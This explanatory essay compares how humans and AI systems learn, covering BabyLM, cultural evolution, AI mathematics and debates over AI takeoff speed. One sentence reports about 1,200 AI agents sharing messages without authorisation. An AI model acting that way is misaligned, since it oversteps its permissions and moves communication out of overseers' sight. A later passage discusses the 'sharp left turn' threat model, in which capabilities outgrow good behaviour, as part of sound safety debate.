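BabyLM entrants have tried adding images and AI teachers to text training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models, and no entry with an AI teacher beat the best text-only ones. But a captioned photograph is a poor substitute for seeing and handling an object, and the teachers mostly corrected or graded text. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Gert Westermann says children learn language so easily because "they take an active role in their learning".

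Large commercial models get far more teaching. Dwarkesh says each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. A student might attempt a textbook problem once or twice, while in a common training method the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

### Does culture count twice?

The collective brain account gives a reason to count earlier generations' experience as part of a child's training data when comparing the child with an AI system. A child learns the conclusions of many earlier lives without going through the failures that led to them, so the data from the child's own lifetime greatly understates the experience needed to produce what the child knows.

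As an illustration, if 100 billion people have lived and each heard 50 million words, together they heard $5 \times 10^{18}$ words, about 400,000 times as many as Trinity Large's corpus contains. If we count all of these words as a child's training data and add none of them to the model's, human learning looks very inefficient.

But the people who wrote the model's text had the same ancestors. If $C$ is the cost of producing the culture, $h$ is what the child takes in and $m$ is what the model takes in, the full comparison is

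$$\frac{C+m}{C+h}$$

With these numbers the ratio differs from 1 by less than three parts in a million, because the shared term is so large that it hides the difference in how well the child and the model learn. Subtracting it from both totals leaves $m$ and $h$, the amounts of transmission that each learner needs. Inherited culture is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the gap in sample efficiency, even though it does mean that a person's knowledge shouldn't be credited to that person alone.

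The computer scientist Anna Rogers (2026) supports one premise of this argument, that language models also depend on human knowledge. She says developers can generate extra examples to teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summaries and the patterns of the language have to keep coming from people. She contrasts this with games, where a program that has the rules can create its own experience.

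Synthetic data, text that AI models generate to train other models, does little to change this. VentureBeat reports that Arcee trained Trinity Large on more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, nearly half of its corpus, but the models that generated this text had learned from people.

The BabyLM organisers have had to decide whether a teacher model's training text counts as the student's data. Under their 2026 rules, text written by an AI teacher counts only for its length, however much text the teacher was trained on. If the student is given the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, all the teacher's training text counts too. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Edman and Fraser used a large language model to summarise and translate the training text, then made their own model bigger and had it process text character by character. It scored 11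 points above the baseline and ranked first in the multilingual category when they submitted it. Its data came within the word limit, but the model that prepared the data had learned from far more text, and the student benefited much as a child does from a well-read teacher.

Inherited culture doesn't cancel out exactly when a child is compared with a model, because they inherit different parts of it. A model's training text covers far more subjects than any child will study, but it leaves out much of what people show one another and never write down, such as how a Netsilik hunter felt out the shape of a seal's breathing hole. These differences affect what each learner can know, but they don't explain why a model needs so many more examples than a child to learn things that people have often described in writing.

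The cultural intelligence hypothesis is largely about the size of $h$. The toddlers in the 2007 experiment usually solved a puzzle after one demonstration, and apes rarely did. If the hypothesis is right, people evolved to learn unusually well from a small amount of transmission, and the comparison with AI measures the same ability on a much larger scale. In a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh put Henrich's argument to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that imitation is a small addition to trial and error and to learning to predict what will happen.

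### Were the lessons made for human learners?

Subtracting inherited culture from both sides of the comparison assumes that humans and AI systems can use it equally easily. Experiments published in 2008 by Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith suggest a reason to doubt this. People learned invented names for moving coloured shapes. Each person saw only some of the names but had to name all the shapes, and those answers became the next person's lesson. Over ten generations, the languages became easier to learn. In one version, the researchers removed duplicate names before passing a language on, and parts of words came to stand for colour, shape or movement, although nobody had set out to design such a system.

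Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued in the same year that real languages have adapted to human brains in this way. A child's guess about how a new word or sentence works tends to be right because earlier learners had similar brains and made similar guesses. Chater and Christiansen (2010) contrast this with learning about nature, which hasn't adapted to human learners, so a physicist's first guess about falling objects has no such advantage.

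An AI model may be closer to the physicist's position when it learns English. If so, part of the value of past human learning is available only to humans, and the model needs more data to make up for it. Some of the child's measured efficiency would then come from the lesson rather than the brain.

Some of the BabyLM results fit this idea. Many entrants have used a curriculum, which presents easy material before hard material as a school does, but other changes have worked better. In *Language Exposure Matters* (2026), the best result came from shuffling three languages together from the start instead of beginning with one. Edman and Fraser also note that some data a child would probably encounter, such as speech to children, lowers models' scores on standard tests. This may be because the tests favour the grammar of written English, which adults seldom use with toddlers.

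Other experiments suggest that language models share part of the human advantage. Lukas Galke, Yoav Ram and Limor Raviv (2024) found that neural networks, like people, learned invented languages better when the words had a regular structure. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) found that small models trained on the BabyLM text learned ordinary English more easily than versions with scrambled word order or unnatural grammatical rules. Languages adapted to people over thousands of years, and a plausible reason they also suit these models is that researchers have spent decades choosing designs that work well on human language.

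It is therefore still unclear how much of the gap this advantage explains. A direct test would have people and models learn a system that no human learner had shaped. Rachit Dubey and colleagues came close in 2018 with a simple video game. People finished it in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised the ladders, keys and other objects. Removing most of these cues made little difference to a learning program, which had no prior knowledge of such objects. People were fast at the original game partly because they shared a culture with its designer.

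### Did evolution do the early training?

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called a model's first training on huge amounts of text "crappy evolution" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that animals begin life with a great deal already built in. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, which it can't have learned. On this view, comparing a child with an untrained network ignores the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that prepared the child.

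Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but it is about 750 megabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters has four possible values and so carries two bits. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and storing even one bit for each would take about 17,000 genomes. Nearly all the detail in an adult's brain must therefore come from how the brain grows and what the person experiences.

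This is a strong argument against the idea that people are born with anything like a trained model's knowledge, but it doesn't show that evolution contributed little. A good learning rule might be very hard to find and still take up very little space, just as the program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the trained model. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that the most important thing evolution produced was a set of goals that direct what the brain learns, and these could easily fit into the genome.

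Evolution also doesn't cancel out of the comparison as neatly as culture does, because children inherit the brain that evolution produced, while a model gets only what people with such brains have written. The closest equivalent for AI is the researchers' search over designs, but developers almost never include failed experiments in a model's data total. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that well-funded BabyLM teams can try more settings before they submit a model, which the limit on training words doesn't prevent.

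Another possible explanation is that the brain is simply bigger, since larger models learn more from the same data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a formula in 2022 that predicts a model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

When developers divide computing power optimally between model size $N$ and training data $D$, the second term is about 0.82 times the third. The second term vanishes for an infinitely large model, so the third could grow by a factor of 1.82 without increasing the error. The model would then need about 8.5 times less data ($1.82^{1/0.28}$). Dwarkesh makes the same argument and rounds this to ten. The formula comes from models far smaller than a brain and may not hold at that scale, but it suggests that size alone can't explain a 100,000-fold gap.

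### Which comparison answers which question?

An employer who wants to know how quickly a worker or an AI system can learn a new job has little reason to count culture or evolution as training data. Both learners already have their general education, so what matters is the extra practice. Dwarkesh points out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. He estimates that even with 16 years of everyday experience added, this is at least a thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their cars. He also says that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. This comparison is less one-sided than he suggests, because a trained model can often use unfamiliar software after reading its manual once. But unless developers train the model further or store what it learned, it has to read the manual again next time.

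Poor sample efficiency may not matter much to the company that sells the system. If an AI model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person but its copies do the work of a million people, it needs only a hundredth as much practice per worker as people do. Dwarkesh accepts this and thinks very inefficient training can still be profitable.

Any estimate of what it would take to reproduce a civilisation's knowledge without anyone to copy has to include all the earlier trial and error, for both people and AI systems. A child given 100 million words containing no inherited know-how would be at least as badly off as the lost explorers, and a model trained on the same words would have nothing useful to learn either. Whether AI systems can add to the stock of knowledge is a separate question.

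When we judge a learning algorithm, we want to know how well it works, so it doesn't matter how long people or evolution took to find it. But the learners need similar preparation and the same lessons, and the lessons shouldn't suit one of them better. BabyLM controls the number of words a model is trained on but can't give it a baby's brain or daily experience. It is better for testing whether grammar can be learned from a limited amount of text than for ranking children against machines.

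### One person, a library or a profession?

Comparisons can also mislead by matching a model with the wrong number of people. Trinity Large's corpus contains about as many words as 130,000 thirteen-year-olds have encountered in total. Comparing it with one child's experience would be fair if the model knew only what one child knows. A model that can draft contracts, explain chemistry and write software covers the work of many occupations, so either its data should be compared with a large group's or its abilities with one person's. However, 130,000 children in one city hear many of the same things, so adding more children increases their combined knowledge much more slowly than their combined word count.

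Comparing an AI model with one person is appropriate for measuring how well a single mind learns. In a test of factual knowledge, a person working from memory is at a disadvantage because the model's training data already includes much of what a library holds. A fairer test would give the person access to a library and enough time to use it. Many AI systems can now search the web, so both the person and the AI would then be looking things up.

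To judge whether AI could take over a whole field, it is better to compare it with the profession than with an individual practitioner. Doctors consult specialists, check one another's decisions and train their successors, and no single doctor could keep medicine going. Scoring higher than most doctors on an exam doesn't show that an AI system can do what the profession does. But a system that can't match the whole profession may still be better than any one doctor a patient could see.

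Another difference is that developers can copy a trained model almost for free, while a profession has to teach every new member. Once a profession has trained 130,000 people, they have together taken in at least as many words as Trinity Large, and the profession has to start again with the next generation.

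## Can AI systems add to culture, or only pass it on?

A company can copy a trained AI model as often as it likes, but copying only preserves what the model already contains. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that people still have to add anything new. They describe large AI models as a technology that, like writing, print and libraries, gives people access to what others have worked out.

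Unlike a library, these models reorganise information, so Farrell and colleagues also compare them with markets. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a shopper can use it without knowing how anyone made the goods. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter gets a condensed version of millions of earlier letters, shaped by the judgements of people who rated the model's answers.

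On this view, it is a mistake to see current models as early versions of independent minds. People observe the world, revise their ideas when the evidence changes and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that a machine might do this one day, but they don't expect larger versions of current designs to do it. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

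This argument is convincing about where the models' knowledge comes from, but it doesn't settle whether they can add to it. Markets, one of the technologies the models are compared to, produce new information in the form of prices, which no single buyer or seller had. Farrell and colleagues also suggest that models could reveal connections across human knowledge that nobody has noticed. If inventions are mostly recombinations, finding such a connection would often be an invention. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding answers that pass a check, so a model can be rewarded for a solution that appears in no text.

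### Choosing an unusual tool

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested an earlier version of the argument in *Imitation versus Innovation* by comparing how well people and AI models could find a substitute for a missing tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but only the teapot has the right shape.

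*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) reports that adults chose correctly 95.7% of the time and children 85.2%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-4 and 58.9% for the older GPT-3.5. When asked only which object went best with the usual tool, GPT-4 did about as well as people. Yiu and her colleagues concluded that learning from text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

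That gap had nearly closed within two years. Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems with four options each, two of them tempting but wrong. Adults averaged 88.2%. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 86.0% when the researchers told it to assess each object before choosing, and the difference was not statistically significant. With nine options, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o scored 71.0%, but the researchers didn't ask the model to assess each object in that version.

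In one problem from an earlier round, the task was to choose something to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, while both GPT models tended to choose a peeler, rejecting the ruler as too blunt. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn how a thin, hard edge cuts soft food without handling such objects.

In all these problems, the experimenters had already listed the right object, and choosing a tool is easier than thinking of one, as the hook experiment with children showed. Newer tests are more demanding. In *CreativityBench* (2026), ten recent models could often pick a plausible object but failed to identify which part to use and the physical mechanism that would make it work. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) uses pictures to set similar problems, such as noticing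 that a key's serrated edge can cut the tape on a box, and reports that these are also difficult for models. Both tests date from May 2026, so stronger models may already do better. The results suggest that AI models are better at identifying what objects are for than at working out how their parts behave.

### Machine culture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, including Henrich and Derex, offered a broader view in *Machine culture* (2023), which they define as culture that machines generate or mediate. AI systems can influence all three processes in cultural evolution by producing new variants, passing on existing ones, and affecting which ones spread. A recommendation system, for example, helps select culture by determining which songs or articles people see.

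The game of Go provides good evidence that a machine can add something people then adopt. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, with the help of a move that commentators first took for a mistake. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They found that after programs surpassed people, players made better decisions and tried new moves more often, and those new moves tended to be better than before. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, so its strategies can't have been a summary of human games.

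People don't always keep what a machine discovers. In an earlier experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues placed an algorithm in chains of people learning to solve a planning problem. The algorithm found better solutions than people usually did, and the participants right after it improved. Participants further down the chain soon lost the gain, apparently because the solutions went against people's habits. Go professionals had years to study the programs' moves, and they had much more reason to learn them because they lost games if they didn't.

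### AI-made mathematics

The largest collection of claimed AI discoveries is now in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

Even a correct Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true. Mathematicians still have to decide whether that statement matches the manuscript's claim, whether anyone had proved it before, and whether it matters. Doing this for 722 manuscripts will take them much longer than a few days, so the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much the model has added.

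The problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show why checking for earlier results is important. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions. His site had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know about those solutions. GPT-5's search was useful, but it produced no new solutions.

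A clearer case followed in January 2026, when AI systems produced a proof for Erdős problem 728. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody found the same result in earlier work, though people did find similar results with similar proofs. By the standards historians apply to people, this is a small discovery, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI models can only pass on what people have already found.

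### Is machine recombination different?

Even if the proof of problem 728 only rearranged known methods, as a critic could argue, it could still count as an addition to culture. Most modern patents also rearrange known technologies, and nobody concludes that their inventors added nothing. There is no obvious reason to apply a stricter standard to a machine.

People and AI systems still tend to combine different things. Farrell and colleagues point out that large models are most accurate in situations common in their training data, and least accurate in rare or new ones. A model that favours probable answers tends to produce obvious combinations, which score low on Simonton's measure of creativity.

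A second program can partly correct this by testing the results. In 2025 DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite computer programs, scores each version automatically and starts the next round from the best ones. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Strict selection among chance changes can produce something new even if most of the changes are dull.

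Machines also loosen Weitzman's limit on growth, because they can test some ideas far faster than people can. At one combination a second, a computer could test every pair of 100 ideas in 83 minutes, and every combination of three in less than two days. This works only when a computer can do the test. A new drug still has to go through trials in people, and a new crop has to grow.

The more important difference may be where new parts come from, such as the physical effects that Derex thinks keep human culture open-ended. An AI system that works only with text can combine effects people have described, but it can't observe one that nobody has written down. A system that runs laboratory equipment could, so this limit doesn't apply to all machines. Mathematics largely avoids the problem because a proof needs no new observation of the physical world, so success there is weak evidence of AI's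 ability to invent in chemistry or engineering.

### Can AI agents learn from one another?

Several researchers have tested whether AI agents can learn discoveries from one another and build on them.

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built POLIS, a system in which four small language models, each with 1 to 4 billion parameters, learn mathematics together. They solve generated problems independently, and a solution is kept only if all the other models accept it. The models then rank the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory. Once 1,024 solutions have accumulated, the models train on them.

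The models' average scores on four sets of test questions rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, ending 2.9 to 6.5 points above the best of several methods in which each model learned alone. Mixed groups also improved faster than groups of models of similar size. Peer checking mattered most. Without it, the final average was 37.8 instead of 54.8, below the starting average of 41.5, apparently because the models picked up the group's mistakes.

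POLIS shows that small models can improve by learning from one another, but not that they can add to human knowledge, because the test questions had known answers. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The smallest model's 63% relative improvement on a set of competition problems was a rise from 3.0% to 4.9%, or roughly half a problem out of 30.

Unanimous checking also can't catch a mistake that all the models share. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. AI checkers on a panel may therefore be less independent than their number suggests, especially on questions that no calculation can settle.

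*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a more open-ended experiment. Twenty agents, all using the same language model, start on a grid where they must find food to survive and reproduce. They can leave written notes for others to read, edit or combine. Each agent lives at most 100 time steps, but a run can last 3,000, so later generations can use notes left by agents that died long before. The researchers ran each version of the experiment five times.

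In the main version, the longest chain of notes, each building on an earlier one, averaged 175 notes. One chain began with notes about first meetings and offers to collaborate. Agents later turned these into rules for sharing energy, and then into a master plan that drew on separate maps of food. When agents couldn't read existing notes, the chains were much shorter.

A long line of notes doesn't show that the notes became more useful. In the main version, populations lasted 1,671 time steps on average, while those that couldn't read notes lasted 2,251. The researchers suggest that agents without notes had less information to process. That explanation may be right, but cumulative culture should help people live better, as kayaks helped the Inughuit to hunt. The novelty scores are also hard to interpret. AI models judged both how new each note was and which earlier notes it built on. They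 rated only about 0.4% of the notes in the main version as moderately or highly novel, yet they gave "Hello, I'm alive!", one of the earliest notes in the experiments, the top score.

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) used a task with a clearer measure of success. Two agents had to treat an imaginary alien. One could see the symptoms and act on them, while the other had the treatment instructions. In the hardest version, they had only 150 characters for each round of messages, too few for ordinary English. Between some rounds, they could discuss the problem freely.

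The strongest models used these discussions to invent codes. One pair replaced a 29-word instruction about playing a gentle tone with "@L12gA". Even with such codes, teams failed more often than they succeeded under the tight limit. Weaker models kept using something close to English and never succeeded under that limit.

The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen 0, 1, 5 or 10 earlier rounds, but not the discussions in which the original pair had agreed on the code. Newcomers that had seen more rounds did better, and they often asked their partner about symbols they couldn't work out. A version of Llama that had failed to invent any code learned part of one that a stronger model had created. The bumblebee and chimpanzee experiments tested for this same pattern.

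Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative cultural evolution. They describe such evolution as previously attested only in humans, which overlooks the evidence from other animals. Their conclusion about models is reasonable if "ingredients" is taken literally, because the experiment tested only one handover from an old team to a newcomer, with three repetitions for each setting, and the remaining agent knew the code and could answer questions. A stronger test would replace the agents one after another and see whether the code improved, as Simon Kirby, a co-author, had already done with people.

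Agents can also contact each other outside experiments designed for that purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had shared messages without authorisation.

### How many learners are a thousand copies?

In the collective brain account, progress is faster when learners copy more accurately and when there are more of them. AI systems seem to have an enormous advantage in both.

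Copying is exact only for what is stored in files. What one agent works out during a task is lost unless the agent records it or developers train the model on it, and another agent may not understand the record. In one GlossoGen run using Claude Opus 4.7, the original pair of agents succeeded in 93.9% of rounds when they continued without further discussions, while a team with a newcomer succeeded in 54.5%. In another run, using GPT-5.4, the team with a newcomer did better than the original pair, at 97.0% against 84.8%. Transmission between agents can therefore be unreliable even when every agent is a copy of the same model.

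Large numbers also help less when the learners are alike. If 1,000 learners' results are independent and follow a bell curve, the best is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the learners are instead copies with the same strengths and blind spots, so that 90% of the variance in their results is shared, the best is on average only 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, about the same as the best of four independent learners. If half of the variance is shared, the best of the 1,000 copies does about as well as the best of 55 independent learners.

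Nobody has measured this proportion for AI agents in general, and it surely depends on the task, but several findings suggest it can be high. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared it to a river or a weaver. Using models from different companies may therefore add less variety than one would expect. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that models often give a narrower range of responses than people do, even when researchers assign them different characters. In TerraLingua, removing the agents' assigned personalities did not change the average complexity of their notes.

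However, runs of the same model in GlossoGen produced different codes. The agents began alike, but small early differences led each pair to its own conventions. Separate groups of copies could therefore develop variety if they don't share everything immediately. *TerraLingua* cites work in which groups of language models, like human players, innovated most when they were only partly connected.

Variety can also shrink from one generation of models to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model trains on text from the previous one, rare words and ideas disappear first and the output eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding new text to the original human text, instead of replacing it, can prevent this. Old objects and books protect human cultures in a similar way, as the museum piece did for the Tongan weavers.

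### Does AI make people more alike?

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some using ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, especially those by less creative writers. Each writer therefore had a reason to use AI, even though it made the stories more similar to one another.

AI doesn't always make a group's work less varied. Sucholutsky and colleagues describe a study by Shota Shiiku and others in which 625 people or AI agents were placed in networks where they chose and rewrote each other's stories. Mixed networks ended up with more diverse stories than all-human or all-AI networks. AI models may have a narrow range, but if it differs from the human range, a group that draws on both can produce more varied work. The effect probably depends largely on whether people develop an AI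 system's suggestions or simply accept them.

In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) used Henrich's formal model to compare using AI for suggestions with letting it do most of the work. They assumed that using AI for suggestions makes people's copying errors 20% smaller and narrows the spread of their results by 5%, and that letting AI do most of the work reduces both by 50%. In their simulation, the population that relied heavily on AI was more skilled at first, but the other overtook it after 18 generations. Individuals still tended to switch to heavy use because it gave them better results immediately.

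These results come from a simulation, and the percentages are assumptions that largely determine the outcome, because halving both quantities in Henrich's formula halves the speed at which a skill changes. If the skill that needs about 1,670 learners had 4,000, heavy AI use would halve the speed at which it improves, and light use would more than double it. If it had only 400, people would already be losing the skill without AI. Heavy use would halve the speed of the loss, and light use would almost stop it. The same assumptions that make AI look like a threat to progress in a large population therefore suggest that it could help a small one keep a craft it is about to lose.

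## Does the gap between humans and apes suggest that AI progress will be sudden?

Some researchers look to the human past to estimate how quickly AI systems could start adding to human knowledge on a large scale. The human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts. Yet people have been to the Moon, and the future of the shrinking forests where chimpanzees live depends on people. If a modest change in the brain made that much difference, a modest improvement in an AI system might too.

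### Yudkowsky and Hanson

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on a blog in 2008, in an exchange later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an explosive rise in an AI system's abilities, which he thought might take weeks or even hours.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had worked on the ancestors of humans at much the same slow pace throughout, without taking longer and longer to produce each further gain in intelligence. He therefore saw no sign that improving a mind gets much harder near the human level. He added that an AI system would have an advantage no brain has had, because it could redesign itself.

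Hanson replied that a mind is powerful mainly because it holds many useful things that it and others have learned. In his view, humans pulled ahead when they became able to share what they learned, and no single insight into how minds work could replace this accumulated knowledge. He also expected AI projects to trade what they had learned, so that the whole field would advance together instead of one project leaving the rest behind.

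Later developments gave each side some support. In 2017 Yudkowsky cited the success of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, although games are unusual in letting a program generate its own training data. Language models fit Hanson's view better because they depend on an enormous amount of human writing. But they learn from it through a general method, whereas in the debate Hanson praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday facts by hand.

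### What changes if culture did the work

Most of the growth in human abilities came after the brain had stopped growing. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) that people 100,000 years ago had roughly our anatomy and intelligence, yet they made stone tools while their descendants make nuclear weapons. A difference in brains can't explain the part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees that has opened since then.

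A simple calculation shows how much inheritance could explain. Suppose each generation works out an amount $L$ for itself and also inherits a fraction $f$ of what the previous generation knew. Its total knowledge eventually settles at

$$K = \frac{L}{1-f}$$

If a group passes on half of its knowledge to each new generation, the total settles at $2L$. At 90% it settles at $10L$, and at 99% it settles at $100L$. The last group knows 50 times as much as the first, although its members are no better at working things out.

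This supports Hanson's claim about the past but doesn't rule out sudden change. A modest improvement in copying, from 90% to 99%, makes the eventual total ten times as large. The cultural account therefore makes a jump less likely to come from raw brainpower and more likely to come from transmission. In the 99% example, people would take about 69 generations, or some 1,700 years, to get halfway to that total. Software can make exact copies of what it has stored, and its generations could last months or hours.

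The cultural account also leaves open how large a mental change humans needed before culture could accumulate. Inherited content is not enough, because even apes raised among people don't learn to speak. Yudkowsky could accept everything Hanson said about content and still argue that a small change in the brain made that content usable.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that AI progress would be gradual in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the post revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

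Christiano points out that evolution wasn't mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but selection didn't favor those changes because they would have done little to help an individual chimpanzee survive. Once circumstances made these abilities valuable to our ancestors, selection could improve them quickly. Humans then seemed to leap ahead, though the gap is much smaller in the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

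AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, they should find it early, so usefulness should grow fairly continuously. Richard Ngo calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He notes that the continuous growth Christiano expects is still much faster than any mainstream forecast.

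Research on culture supports the first step. Boyd and Richerson argued that careful observation is of little use until other people know something worth copying. If they are right, the ability to learn this way could have stayed rare for a long time, even though it later proved so valuable.

The same example suggests the best objection to Christiano. Developers may want useful systems, but they train them on narrower goals, such as predicting text or passing automatic checks. They could neglect an ability that becomes valuable only once others are in place. Permanent memory, for instance, isn't much use for storing discoveries until a system makes some worth remembering. Unlike evolution, developers can look ahead, so they are less likely to miss such an ability for long. Still, Christiano's argument is stronger for abilities that developers can measure and sell than for those whose value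 isn't yet obvious.

Another objection is that general reasoning and the capacity for culture seem to have appeared in humans at about the same time, which would be a strange coincidence if only culture mattered. The cultural brain hypothesis offers an explanation, which is that culture built on individual learning and then favoured larger brains. If that is right, we can't tell from modern humans how much of the leap came from reasoning and how much from culture.

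### A leap that happens only once?

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, used the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

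Pope describes human evolution as two learning processes, one inside the other. Natural selection made one small adjustment to the genome per generation. During each lifetime, the brain made billions of learning steps, but nearly everything it learned was lost at death. Once people could pass on even part of what they had learned, each generation could build on the last. In Pope's view, the leap was so large because so much learning had previously been wasted.

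AI training, by contrast, adjusts the model directly, and developers keep the model after each adjustment instead of starting again. Language models also learn from inherited human know-how from the start, and Pope concludes that they have already received the benefit that our ancestors gained all at once. In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Pope thinks cultural transmission fully explains the jump in human abilities.

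One reply is that many animals also pass on information without genes. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, by Jan Kulveit, argues that it would be surprising if such a large gain had been freely available and only humans had taken it. Kulveit adds that about ten thousand generations of genetic change influenced by culture have obscured the evidence. Modern children are unusually good at absorbing knowledge, but that ability could be a result of the human take-off rather than its cause.

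Pope answered that these other channels are roughly full, so they can't carry a growing stock of useful knowledge. The animal evidence partly supports both sides, because transmission didn't begin with humans but animal traditions seem to reach a limit. In the calculation above, even a gradual improvement in transmission can have a very large effect.

Byrnes offers a stronger objection. He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only one of the three things that progress requires, which are producing and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and continuing to build on them. Language models are clearly good at transmitting ideas. Without the other two abilities, they might know most of what people know but add to it only slowly or with human help.

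Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. He argues that an AI system with the same judgement in every field could go far beyond existing knowledge, as people have. He also denies that the human leap happened only once, since people are still adding to their knowledge and changing the world as they do.

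In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models did not have all three abilities to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved new mathematical results, which makes that claim look weaker. But in mathematics a proof checker can select the correct proofs, and no equally reliable check exists for business strategy or moral philosophy, two of his other examples. Developers can also train later models on solutions that pass such a check, though so far people have mostly decided how to do that.

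Pope's own argument suggests another possible leap. AI systems inherit human culture, but they lose much of what they work out while people use them, just as much of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. If developers found a reliable way to combine the experience of millions of copies, AI systems could gain something like what our ancestors gained from culture, and much faster. The gain would be limited, though, because the copies are similar to one another.

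Even then, Byrnes expects the transition to happen more gradually than in a single training run, and suggests it might take a couple of years.

### Does AI research now feed on itself?

In the comments on his review, Byrnes distinguishes this kind of learning from AI systems doing AI research. People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without redesigning their brains, whereas an AI system could help build a more capable successor. The nearest human equivalent is the slow feedback between culture and brain size, so human history is weak evidence about how fast AI systems could improve AI, and evidence from AI companies is more useful.

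*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level) have both roughly tripled each year. Their figures imply that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the process to sustain itself, those seven points would have to make researchers productive enough to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

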